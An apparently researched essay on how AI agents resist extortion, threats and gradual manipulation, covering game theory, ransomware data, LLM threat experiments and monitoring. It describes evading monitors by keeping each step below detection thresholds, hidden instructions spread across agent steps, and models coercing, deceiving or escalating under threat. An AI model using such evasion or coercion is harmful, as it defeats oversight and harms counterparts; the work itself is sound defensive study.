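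The partner still controls the size of both surpluses. If it always defects, both players earn 1 per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and earns 41/11, or 3.73, while the partner earns 21/11, or 1.91. An extortioner can demand more than three times its partner's surplus, but the partner's payoff from cooperating then falls towards 1, which gives the partner less reason to cooperate. Even then, the extortioner's own payoff stays below 13/3.

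That limit is also the most any fixed conditional strategy could earn in this game against a partner that responds well. An extortionate partner therefore leads a learner rather than manipulating it in the strict sense. A low-swap-regret rule that chooses among policies for whole matches would learn to give in to extortion.

### Why a learner gives in

Suppose a partner that has been defecting in every round cooperates once, then goes back to defecting. It loses 1 point in the round when it cooperates. The extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each cooperative move it cooperates again with probability 1/2. It therefore makes 7/13 cooperative moves on average, each worth 4 extra points to the partner. The partner's average net gain is 28/13 − 1 = 15/13 points, so a learner that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff starts to cooperate more. The extortioner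 gains 45/13 points, three times as much.

Press and Dyson simulated such learners against an extortioner that kept its own surplus at five times its partner's. In every run, the learner ended up at the highest payoff the extortioner allowed, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) proves that every path of improving payoffs leads to full cooperation even if players value future rounds less than present ones. With the payoffs above, the proof requires each round to be worth more than half as much as the one before.

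Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory doesn't let a learner score any higher against an opponent that reacts only to the last round. Agents can discover extortion without a designer's help. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained against naive learners arrived at strategies close to Press and Dyson's, and networks trained by Weis and colleagues learned to extort a model that adapted in context.

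The learner correctly calculates that full cooperation earns the most if the extortioner never changes its strategy, but the extortioner may be adapting too.

### Making greed unprofitable

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the usual analysis by fixing the partner's strategy and letting the extortioner adapt. An extortioner has two settings: the factor χ, which is 3 in the example above, and a scale φ, there 1/26, which determines how strongly it reacts to each round. Chen and Fu call a strategy unbending if the extortioner's average payoff s against it does not depend on φ and

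∂s/∂χ < 0 for every χ above 1.

The extortioner then loses income whenever it demands more, and does best by lowering χ to 1, which means a fair split.

One unbending rule is to cooperate with probability 1, 0.3, 0.8 or 0.2 after CC, CD, DC or DD, with the agent's own move first. This is also a zero-determinant strategy, but a generous one. It keeps the agent's shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 at twice its partner's shortfall, so the agent never earns more than its partner. When this rule meets an extortioner, both fixed relations must hold at once, and solving them gives the extortioner

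s = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

The table compares this with what happens when the agent always cooperates.

| Extortioner's factor | Always cooperating: extortioner, agent | Generous rule: extortioner, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

The extortioner still earns more than the agent at every extortion factor above 1, but the generous rule removes the reward for extortion.

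Some other well-known cooperative rules lack this property. Tit-for-tat holds an extortioner to 1 point per round at every factor above 1, so an extortioner that adjusts its demand in small steps gains nothing by becoming slightly less greedy. Under these payoffs, greedier extortioners earn more against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. By Chen and Fu's formula, an extortioner earns 2.36 against it with a factor of 3 and up to 2.67 with larger factors. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only in games where the pair earns less in total when one player defects alone than when both defect.

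Chen and Fu also found that the PSO Gambler, a strategy that other researchers had optimized by computer for high scores, is unbending. After the same four outcomes, it cooperates with probability 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12 respectively. It came fourth in a tournament of 204 strategies that Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) reported in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. It averaged 2.91 points per round, although it outscored its opponent in only 21% of matches. An extortioner with a factor of 2 outscored its opponent in 85% of matches but came 200th, with 1.82 points per round, because mutual defection lowered its score. The ranking depends on which other strategies take part, and Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, found no strategy that did well in every kind of tournament.

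### Which partners become fair

An unbending rule can also steer learners that aren't extortioners, but some may settle on defection. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) shows this in a simpler game, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Suppose b is 4 and c is 1, and the unbending player cooperates with probability 1, 3/4, 0 or 5/16 after CC, CD, DC or DD, respectively. A learner that never cooperates after a defection, and returns cooperation less than one time in seven, earns more by returning it even less often. Chen and Fu's other paper shows that generous rules lead the learner to cooperate from every starting point in the same game.

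The party that changes more slowly has the advantage here too, so an agent that holds to a fair rule must change more slowly than its partner, or at least keep part of its rule fixed. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated two populations that played each other and evolved at different speeds. The slower population learned to extort the faster one and took more than 90% of the surplus. A designer who wants an agent to hold to a fair rule should therefore prevent any process that tunes the agent for short-term earnings from changing that rule.

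Unbending rules can also keep extortion from spreading when players copy successful neighbours. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, simulated players on a grid. With only extortioners and unconditional cooperators present, extortioners could make up half the population if they demanded enough. When the researchers added the PSO Gambler, extortioners stayed below a third of the population however much they demanded.

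This evidence is weaker for a single agent facing a single supplier. Extortioners on a grid sometimes meet each other and then get only 1 point each, a penalty that a lone extortionate supplier avoids. The researchers also assumed that payoffs had only a slight effect on which strategies spread.

### People against extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested how people respond to extortion. Sixty students each played 60 rounds for money against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. They did not know their opponent was a program. Always cooperating would have earned them the most against any of the four.

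Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one student in thirty facing generous ones. The extortionate programs outscored the students but earned less per round (€0.19 to €0.21) than the generous programs (about €0.24).

Resisting cost the students money and gained them nothing in return, because the programs never adapted. Against the more extortionate program, a student who cooperated in 10% fewer rounds lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. Students who faced that program took home an average of €17.65, including a €10 fee for taking part, while those who faced the most generous program took home €26.78.

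Hilbe and colleagues thought it unlikely that the students had simply needed more time to learn what paid best, because the generous programs were just as hard to predict and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

People may resist extortion mainly when they think they could change their partner's behaviour. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes longer games in which people knew they were facing a computer. They eventually cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more.

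### Recognising extortion from a record of play

An agent that follows the generous rule with everyone doesn't need to identify extortioners, because it cooperates fully with any partner that does the same. But a designer may want the agent to resist only when it has evidence of extortion, or an evaluator may want to know whether a partner has been extorting it.

Knight and colleagues developed a test for this. It counts how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes, then finds the φ and χ that best satisfy

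change after each outcome ≈ φ × [(player's payoff − 1) − χ × (partner's payoff − 1)],

which is the pattern in the first table. A factor above 1 with a small squared error suggests extortion. In matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times, the test estimated factors of 2, 3 and 10 as 2.00, 3.00 and 10.01.

Short records are much less reliable. Knight and colleagues describe a 20-round match in which an extortioner with a factor of 2 cooperated two times out of two after CC, one out of five after CD, three out of eight after DC and never after DD. Their formula gives a factor of 1.94 for these counts, close to the true value. But if the extortioner had cooperated only once after CC, with the other counts unchanged, the estimate would have been about 10 and the squared error even smaller. A purchasing agent with fifty orders would have little more data.

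An agent that has already given in always cooperates, so it never sees how its partner reacts to defection, which is half of the pattern. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the observed player's overall rate of cooperation, but this is only a guess. The agent could learn more by defecting occasionally, but a fair partner might retaliate.

Even a long record doesn't show whether a partner defects on purpose. The test gives a factor of 1.24 and almost no error for Joss, a strategy that copies its partner's last move but defects 10% of the time after its partner cooperates. An honest supplier that tries to play tit-for-tat but fails to deliver one order in ten would leave the same record.

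### When holding out costs too much

The generous rule treats that honest supplier as a mild extortioner. If the agent always cooperated, it would earn 2.70 per round and the supplier 3.20. Under the generous rule, they earn 2.30 and 2.65 respectively, because each late delivery can set off a series of retaliations. No rule based only on moves can distinguish an honest supplier from a mild extortioner. The agent could instead ask the supplier to make up each shortfall. An honest supplier would lose little by doing this, while an extortioner would be giving back what it had gained.

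Against an extortioner that never adapts, holding out only loses income. With a factor of 3, the agent earns 1.40 per round under the generous rule, 27% less than the 1.91 it would get by giving in. If the extortioner does become fair, the agent earns 3 per round from then on. Over fifty orders, holding out earns more overall only if the supplier becomes fair by about the 34th. A supplier may need longer than that to work out from a noisy record that its demands are costing it money.

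Some extortioners have a reason to continue even when their partners resist. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of people play 49 rounds and in some games offered a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10% ahead of the other player. Those who won the bonus tended to play like extortioners, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. They earned less from the game itself than generous players did in games with no bonus, but the €10 more than made up the difference. A sales team with a bonus for beating its customers' target prices might behave the same way.

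Extortion also tends to appear when one side has more power, as Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player can leave, but a purchasing agent can often buy elsewhere. A second approved supplier limits what the first can demand, even if the first never adapts.

The agent also needs to know what a fair split would be. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same payoffs, so equal shares are an obvious standard. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that when the players' positions differ, they can reasonably aim for outcomes other than mutual cooperation. A purchasing agent, for example, rarely knows its supplier's costs. If it overestimates the supplier's profit, it will treat a fair price as extortion and may drive away a supplier barely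 covering its costs.

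## Committing in advance to ignore threats

An extortionate supplier can profit without stating a threat, but some counterparts threaten openly. Suppose a supplier tells the purchasing agent to pay an extra 100 or wait an extra week for its next shipment, though holding the goods would cost the supplier 20 in storage. This is a threat, meaning a proposal to harm the target unless it gives in, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. A designer can try to make such threats unprofitable by committing the agent in advance to ignore them.

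In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats, which would hurt both sides if carried out, from warnings, which would hurt only the recipient. If a supplier says it will stop delivering because the price no longer covers its costs, this is a warning, because stopping would hurt the agent but not the supplier. The agent should treat it as information and decide whether to pay more. Lawful sanctions need a separate exception. A supplier that sues over an unpaid invoice may spend more on lawyers than it recovers, but it is enforcing a contract that the agent's owner signed. An agent that ignored every sanction that hurts the party imposing it would break its owner's contracts, and might even resist its own operator's attempts to correct it.

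Threateners can exploit these exceptions. The agent rarely knows a supplier's costs, so a supplier can disguise a threat as a warning by claiming that its costs have risen.

### When a threat pays

Let g be what the threatener gains if the target yields, c what it would pay to carry out the threat, and p the chance that the target yields. A threatener that always carries out its threats expects to earn

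pg − (1 − p)c,

compared with 0 if it makes no threat. Threatening therefore does not pay when

p < c/(g + c).

In the supplier's case, g is 100 and c is 20, so the limit is 20/120, or 1/6. The agent can deter the supplier without refusing every time, as long as it yields less than one time in six.

The harm to the target does not appear in this condition. A threat to do 10,000 of damage is no more profitable than a threat to do 200 if the target is equally likely to yield to both. The threatener's own loss, c, does matter. If c were 1 instead of 20, the agent would have to yield less than 1% of the time to make threats unprofitable. If the threatener can drop a failed threat without losing anything, any chance of yielding makes the threat worth trying.

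Some threats also take preparation. If the threatener spends k on this before making its demand, the limit on how often the agent can yield rises to (c + k)/(g + c). If k is 10, the agent can yield up to a quarter of the time.

### Why judging each threat separately invites more

Suppose the delayed shipment would cost the agent's owner 600. Paying 100 is better than losing 600, so an agent that considers each threat separately will always pay. Every threat then earns the supplier 100, and other suppliers who hear about it have the same reason to threaten the agent.

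Learning from experience doesn't correct this, because the agent's records contain only the threats it received. Paying beat refusing by 500 each time, so an agent using a low-regret rule learns to pay. Regret doesn't account for how the counterpart would have reacted, so it leaves out the threats that a reputation for refusing would have prevented. Low swap regret doesn't help either, because a supplier that always carries out its threats is leading the learner rather than manipulating it.

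### What makes a commitment work

Threateners also have a credibility problem, which the Effective Altruism Foundation describes in its research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off. In a single encounter, a threatener that cares only about its own payoff would back down, and a target that knew this would refuse. To be believed, the threatener needs a record of carrying out its threats or a way to make backing down impossible.

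The target's refusal has the same weakness. If the threat is believable and the target would lose more from the threatened harm than from meeting the demand, refusing is the worse choice once the threat arrives. The designer therefore has to commit the agent to refusing before the threatener decides whether to make the threat, and the threatener has to see the commitment, believe it and expect it to last.

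For example, a company could publish a rule that its purchasing agent never pays more because of a threat, and enforce the rule with payment software that the agent can't override. Suppliers would then know that threatening the agent can't get them more money. The rule wouldn't deter suppliers if it were hidden in the agent's instructions, so a designer who conceals how the agent learns should still publish how it treats threats. If a manager can easily waive the rule, suppliers will threaten the manager instead.

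AI agents may one day make more convincing commitments by showing each other their code. But the Effective Altruism Foundation points out that even if two robots each proved what their programs would output, neither could be sure that this output controls which button the other robot presses.

A commitment to ignore threats can go wrong, and if it is hard to reverse, the agent may be unable to abandon it in time. In a story by Parfit, a man on a desert island forces another to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The victim makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, and the threats stop. Later, the man with the bomb forgets about this change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die.

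### When ignoring threats costs more than paying

Suppose ten suppliers each threaten the purchasing agent once a year, and it settles each time for 100, which costs the company 1,000 in total. If a commitment to ignore threats deters nine of them, the company suffers only the harm the tenth one does. It saves 400 if that harm is 600, but loses an extra 1,000 if the harm is 2,000.

More generally, the commitment saves money only if the threats that still arrive do less harm than the company would have paid in settlements. If each threat does 600 in harm, fewer than 1.7 a year can still arrive, so the commitment must deter more than 83% of threats. If each does 2,000, it must deter more than 95%. Designers will seldom know beforehand whether a commitment will deter that many, because some threateners won't have read the policy and others won't believe it.

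The harm may also fall on people who had no part in the decision. If an agent that manages hospital records refuses a blackmailer, and the blackmailer then publishes the records online, the patients suffer.

### Accepting unfair demands just rarely enough

Complete refusal is wasteful when the two sides are close to agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a graded alternative using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of 10, and if the second player refuses the offer, both get nothing.

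Suppose two agents are dividing 10, a fair share is 5, and the proposer demands 6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for a fair share. The responder still gets 4 most of the time, whereas refusing every unfair demand would leave it with nothing.

| Proposer's demand | Responder accepts slightly less than | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average, about |
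|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

The same reasoning extends to threats. If f is what the threatener would earn by dealing fairly, the target can yield with any probability below

(f + c)/(g + c).

In the ultimatum game, f is 5, g is 6 and c is 0, so the limit is 5/6. In the supplier's case, f is 0 and the limit is again 1/6. In the game of chicken from the ShapeLLM experiments, g is 3, c is the 5 points lost in a crash, and f is 2, the average from taking turns, so the limit is 7/8. A driver facing someone determined to go straight can swerve almost seven times in eight without rewarding that person. The driver then averages about 0.25 points per round, compared with −5 for never swerving.

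The graded policy helps most when carrying out the threat would be expensive for the threatener. It helps much less against the supplier. If the threatened harm is 2,000, yielding one time in six only reduces the expected loss from an undeterred threat to about 1,680.

The policy also depends on estimates that may be wrong. If the agent thinks delaying the shipment costs the supplier 20 but the true figure is 5, it should yield less than 5% of the time. If it yields 16% of the time instead, the supplier makes an average profit of about 12 per threat. When the agent knows little about the threatener's payoffs, refusing outright is safer.

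Repeated demands are another weakness. If the proposer in the ultimatum game can ask again after a refusal, and the responder makes a new random draw each time, a demand of 6 succeeds within two attempts about 97% of the time. The agent should therefore draw once for each dispute and keep to the result.

### When both sides commit first

Yudkowsky holds that sound agents would give others no incentive to threaten them. For example, a proposer gains nothing by committing to demand 6 before the responder has committed to anything, because the responder is equally likely to accept the demand with or without that commitment.

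Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who has written about "commitment races", is less confident about committing in advance. An agent that looks only at the consequences of its next choice will give in to anyone who has already made a binding commitment. Each such agent therefore has an incentive to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems commit to punish bullying but use different standards of a fair bargain. When they meet, each treats the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

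DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, questions the assumption that a threatener will adapt to the target's policy. The target fixes its policy without regard to the threatener's to avoid being exploitable, and the threatener may do the same for the same reason. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to check what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out.

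Two AIs can end up in conflict without either being foolish. Suppose each believes that a demand for half would certainly succeed and that a conflict would leave it with nothing. Demanding 60% is then worthwhile if it thinks the probability that the other will accept is above 5/6. If each is 90% confident that the other will accept, both demand 60% and get nothing.

The graded policy limits the damage when only one side has made an unfair commitment, since a demand of 6 still succeeds almost five times in six. But it can't help once both sides have locked in incompatible demands. To avoid this, agents could make conditional commitments, such as holding firm unless the other side has already committed. Kokotajlo replies that an agent still has to choose its exceptions, and an exception for those who have already committed rewards them for committing early.

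Yudkowsky has also suggested that parties with different ideas of fairness could make a series of offers, each somewhat worse for both, until their offers meet. They would lose part of the gains from cooperating but avoid a fight. DiGiovanni objects that a party expecting the other to back down may refuse to take part, because the procedure makes it safer for the other side to demand more. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) test a different remedy, surrogate goals, which redirect threats to something that matters less to the target.

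DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. The disagreement is about whether designers can rely on this. The danger seems small for a purchasing agent, because its owner can publish a policy long before any dispute and most suppliers can't make irrevocable commitments. It would be greater between two AI systems that can both rewrite their own code and know little about each other.

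### Evidence from ransom payments

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment to release it. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Although more victims were refusing to pay, criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in the year before.

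The threat condition helps explain how both could happen. Leaving data locked costs a criminal almost nothing, so c is close to zero, and an attack becomes unprofitable only when p falls below k/g, the cost of the attack divided by the ransom. Victims paid less often, but the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. Chainalysis has traced about $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Because there were 50% more attacks, the average payment per attack fell by about 39%, or by about a third if the 2025 total reaches $900 million, as Chainalysis expects. Attacks seem to have become less profitable, but they still seem to make money.

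The fall in ransomware payments is only indirect evidence about commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports that Chainalysis attributes the fall to better incident response and closer regulatory scrutiny. Many victims may have refused to pay because they could restore their data, rather than because they had promised never to pay.

Some organisations have made such promises. Covington's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) cites a government estimate that over half of UK businesses have a policy of not paying ransoms, and notes that North Carolina and Florida prohibit public bodies from paying them. The UK government has proposed a similar ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents to the government's consultation expected the ban to deter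 attacks on these organisations. But this is a forecast, and PYMNTS's *Governments Weigh Ransomware Payment Bans as Hackers Grow Bolder* (2026) still described the ban as planned in July 2026.

Jamie MacColl, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), doubts that a partial ban on ransom payments will work. Most hackers who demand ransoms attack whoever they can, so they are unlikely to notice which victims can't pay. MacColl thinks they might notice a ban on all payments. If so, one company's commitment to ignore threats does little against indiscriminate attackers, but a developer whose agents work for thousands of companies might deter them by publishing that commitment and building it into every copy.

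A commitment to ignore threats must also be believable, and attackers have little reason to fear a ban on ransom payments if victims expect to break it. *Ransomware payment ban* (Horton, 2025) describes a survey by the security company Semperis in which private companies overwhelmingly supported a ban for the public sector, but most said they would defy one themselves.

Outside enforcement can deter threats even when victims would pay. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

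### Language models under threat

Language models don't have a sensible policy on threats by default. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, including one in which a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers suggest that pointless threats are rare in training text, so a model may respond as if anyone making a threat has reason to expect it to work.

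Getting varied and discriminating responses required more elaborate prompts. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, but the result still illustrates a general problem. If changing the prompt can change how an agent treats threats, a threatener has little reason to believe the agent will hold firm.

Smith, Guo and colleagues tested newer models in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026). In one experiment, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. One assistant scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad slot or no meeting. It won its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs when it negotiated fairly, and in 53.5% when the researchers told it to coerce the other assistant and gave it tools for imposing penalties. But up to 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting.

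If the coercive assistant could otherwise have had an acceptable slot, it gains 0.5 when the other assistant yields and loses 0.5 when negotiations fail. Coercion therefore raises its average score only if the other assistant yields more than half the time, so an average success rate of 53.5% is barely enough. Results varied widely between models, with coercion raising the coercer's score in 9 of 18 pairings and lowering it in 7. Most of the failed negotiations involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise instead of giving in. Its firmness often kept the coercer from benefiting, but its own user lost the meeting too. Because the coercive assistant was instructed to coerce, the experiment couldn't show whether firmness would have deterred it.

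An agent that reliably ignores threats can still be easy to deceive. In three other settings, a model reviewed requests from another model that it should have rejected. Telling the requesting model to use coercion raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points, while telling it to deceive raised them by 31.2. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time and usually said it did not affect their decision.

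Some models respond to threats by escalating. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats credible. An agent that has committed to ignore threats should instead act as it would have without the threat, which leaves the threatener free to back down. An evaluator should check what an agent does after it refuses, as well as how often it refuses.

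## Escalating to a human when manipulation is suspected

A purchasing agent often can't tell whether a supplier is threatening it or honestly warning that costs have risen. In such cases, the agent can escalate by pausing the decision and passing it to a human. The human may know things the agent doesn't, and the supplier hasn't spent weeks shaping the human's habits. But reviews take time, and people pay less attention the more often an agent interrupts them, so the designer has to decide which suspicions justify a review.

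### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a counterpart is manipulating the agent, L the loss a reviewer would then prevent, and c the cost of the review. The agent should escalate when

pL > c.

If a review costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100, the agent should escalate whenever p is above 5%.

Because manipulation is rare, most alerts can be wrong even when the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 interactions are manipulative, and its detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The detector would then raise 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones.

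| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 14% of the alerts are right, and reviewing them all costs 570. The reviews are worthwhile if each catch saves 100, for a total of 1,600, but not if each saves 30, for a total of 480. The detector is still useful, because reviewing all 1,000 interactions would cost 5,000 and save at most 2,000.

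When each catch saves 30, halving the false alarm rate helps more than catching every case of manipulation. Halving the rate leaves 65 alerts, which cost 325 to review and still save 480, for a net gain of 155. A detector that caught all 20 cases at the old false alarm rate would save 600 but cost 590, for a net gain of 10.

The rule also has to allow for reviewers who make mistakes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for a model that can hand a task to a stronger model. When its answer is ready, the model should hand over if its own chance of being right is below

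q − c/L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, c the cost of handing over and L the cost of a wrong answer. With a cost of 5 and a loss of 100, a perfect reviewer is worth consulting when the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, the limit rises to 15%.

Shaikh also proves an upper bound on the extra loss from using estimated probabilities, and this bound depends on how far the estimates are from the truth. Improving the estimates therefore matters more than refining the rule, and the worst case is a model that is confident and wrong. A successful manipulator makes the agent confident and wrong, so the estimate of p should come from a monitor that the counterpart can't influence.

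### Alarms for slow changes

A counterparty that shapes an agent's behavior in small steps can evade a detector that judges each interaction separately. Suppose a monitor sends an alert when the agent's concessions in a deal are more than 3 standard deviations above their usual level. A supplier that always obtains concessions 1 standard deviation above that level never triggers an alert.

A cumulative-sum alarm adds up these small deviations:

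Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the deviation in interaction t and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero, and the monitor sends an alert when S exceeds a limit h. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, each deviation of 1 adds 0.5, so S reaches 5 after ten such interactions and triggers the alert at the eleventh. Because S never falls below zero, a supplier can't use months of good behavior to offset later deviations.

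Real concessions vary from deal to deal, so the single-interaction limit would eventually catch this supplier by chance. If the variation is normally distributed, that takes about 44 interactions on average, compared with about 10 for the cumulative alarm. The cumulative alarm also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one in 930 interactions instead of one in 740. SAS, a statistical software company, describes choosing the allowance and the limit so that alerts are rare when nothing has changed and come quickly after a shift. *SafeDream* (2026), which uses the method to detect attacks spread over a conversation, cites a proof that the method minimises the delay for a given rate of false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points to lower bounds on the delay that no detector can beat.

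The alarm limits how much a supplier can gain, even one that knows the alarm's settings. Until the alarm goes off, the deviations over n interactions can total at most kn + h. Over fifty orders that is 30, whereas the single-interaction limit of 3 alone would allow 150. But a supplier that keeps every deviation at or below 0.5 can continue indefinitely without triggering the alarm.

The monitor should track the agent's inspections as well as the supplier's deliveries. While the dishonest supplier delivers its first 22 orders in full, its deliveries look normal, but the agent counts the goods less and less often. An alarm triggered by this decline will also go off for honest suppliers, but the review can be as simple as counting one delivery.

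Adding up scores helps only if the detector scores manipulative steps slightly higher than harmless ones. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, spread hidden instructions over several steps of an agent's task, keeping each step below the detector's threshold. When the instructions told the agent to copy a code repository to an outside server, the cumulative sum tended to rise more than after harmless insertions. When the instructions covered a wider range of actions, such as downloading files, they scored no higher than harmless text and the sum did not rise. The first result comes from only four attacks and six harmless comparisons, so it is weak evidence of how well such alarms work in practice.

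A monitor also needs to know what normal behaviour looks like. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models' performance in long conversations began to decline at the first turn, before the monitor had established a baseline. If a supplier starts shaping an agent's behaviour on the first day, its influence could likewise become part of the baseline. The designer can avoid this by comparing the agent with a frozen copy that has never dealt with that supplier. The paper also found that alarm settings transferred badly between models. A cumulative-sum alarm tuned on GPT-4o-mini detected deliberately introduced changes in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

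### Whether models escalate at the right time

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight language models decide when to involve a human. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. To separate a model's caution from its confidence, the researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. They then estimated each model's "implicit threshold", the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

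If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review, an agent should ideally escalate when its prediction is less than 75% likely to be right (1 − 1/4). The models' actual thresholds varied widely, even within the same model family. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%, while the smaller Qwen3.5 model's was 56% and the larger one's was 81%. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated threshold was above 100%, so it tended to escalate even when its prediction was very likely to be right. A designer who switches to a larger or smaller version of the same model could therefore greatly change the number of reviews without meaning to.

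The researchers tried to correct this by telling two models that an error cost four times as much as a review, by letting them reason more, or by doing both. The table shows how often each model then made the cheaper choice.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

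Fine-tuning worked better. After training on examples that worked out the expected cost of acting, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it had not seen in training. But it needed to be given an accuracy figure. Without one, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. When errors cost four times as much as reviews, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

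A purchasing agent has no such figure for the likelihood that a supplier is manipulating it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested uncertainty about a prediction rather than suspicion of another agent, and a manipulated agent may be very confident. Their results therefore don't show that a model trained to escalate when uncertain will escalate when someone is manipulating it.

A brief search turned up no published test of whether agents call in a human when they suspect another agent of manipulation. The closest was *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), in which a monitor watches an agent while another agent tries to get it to share protected information. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is about to give in, such as shorter or more conditional refusals, offers of workarounds, and acceptance of the other agent's claims to authority. This approach could work even if the agent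 doesn't notice the pressure.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, including towards other agents. When Claude negotiates with another party's agent, it need not follow that agent's instructions. It should be courteous if the other agent is, but may treat that agent with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. Claude should also treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information rather than commands.

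OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, says that untrusted data comes last and the model ignores it by default.

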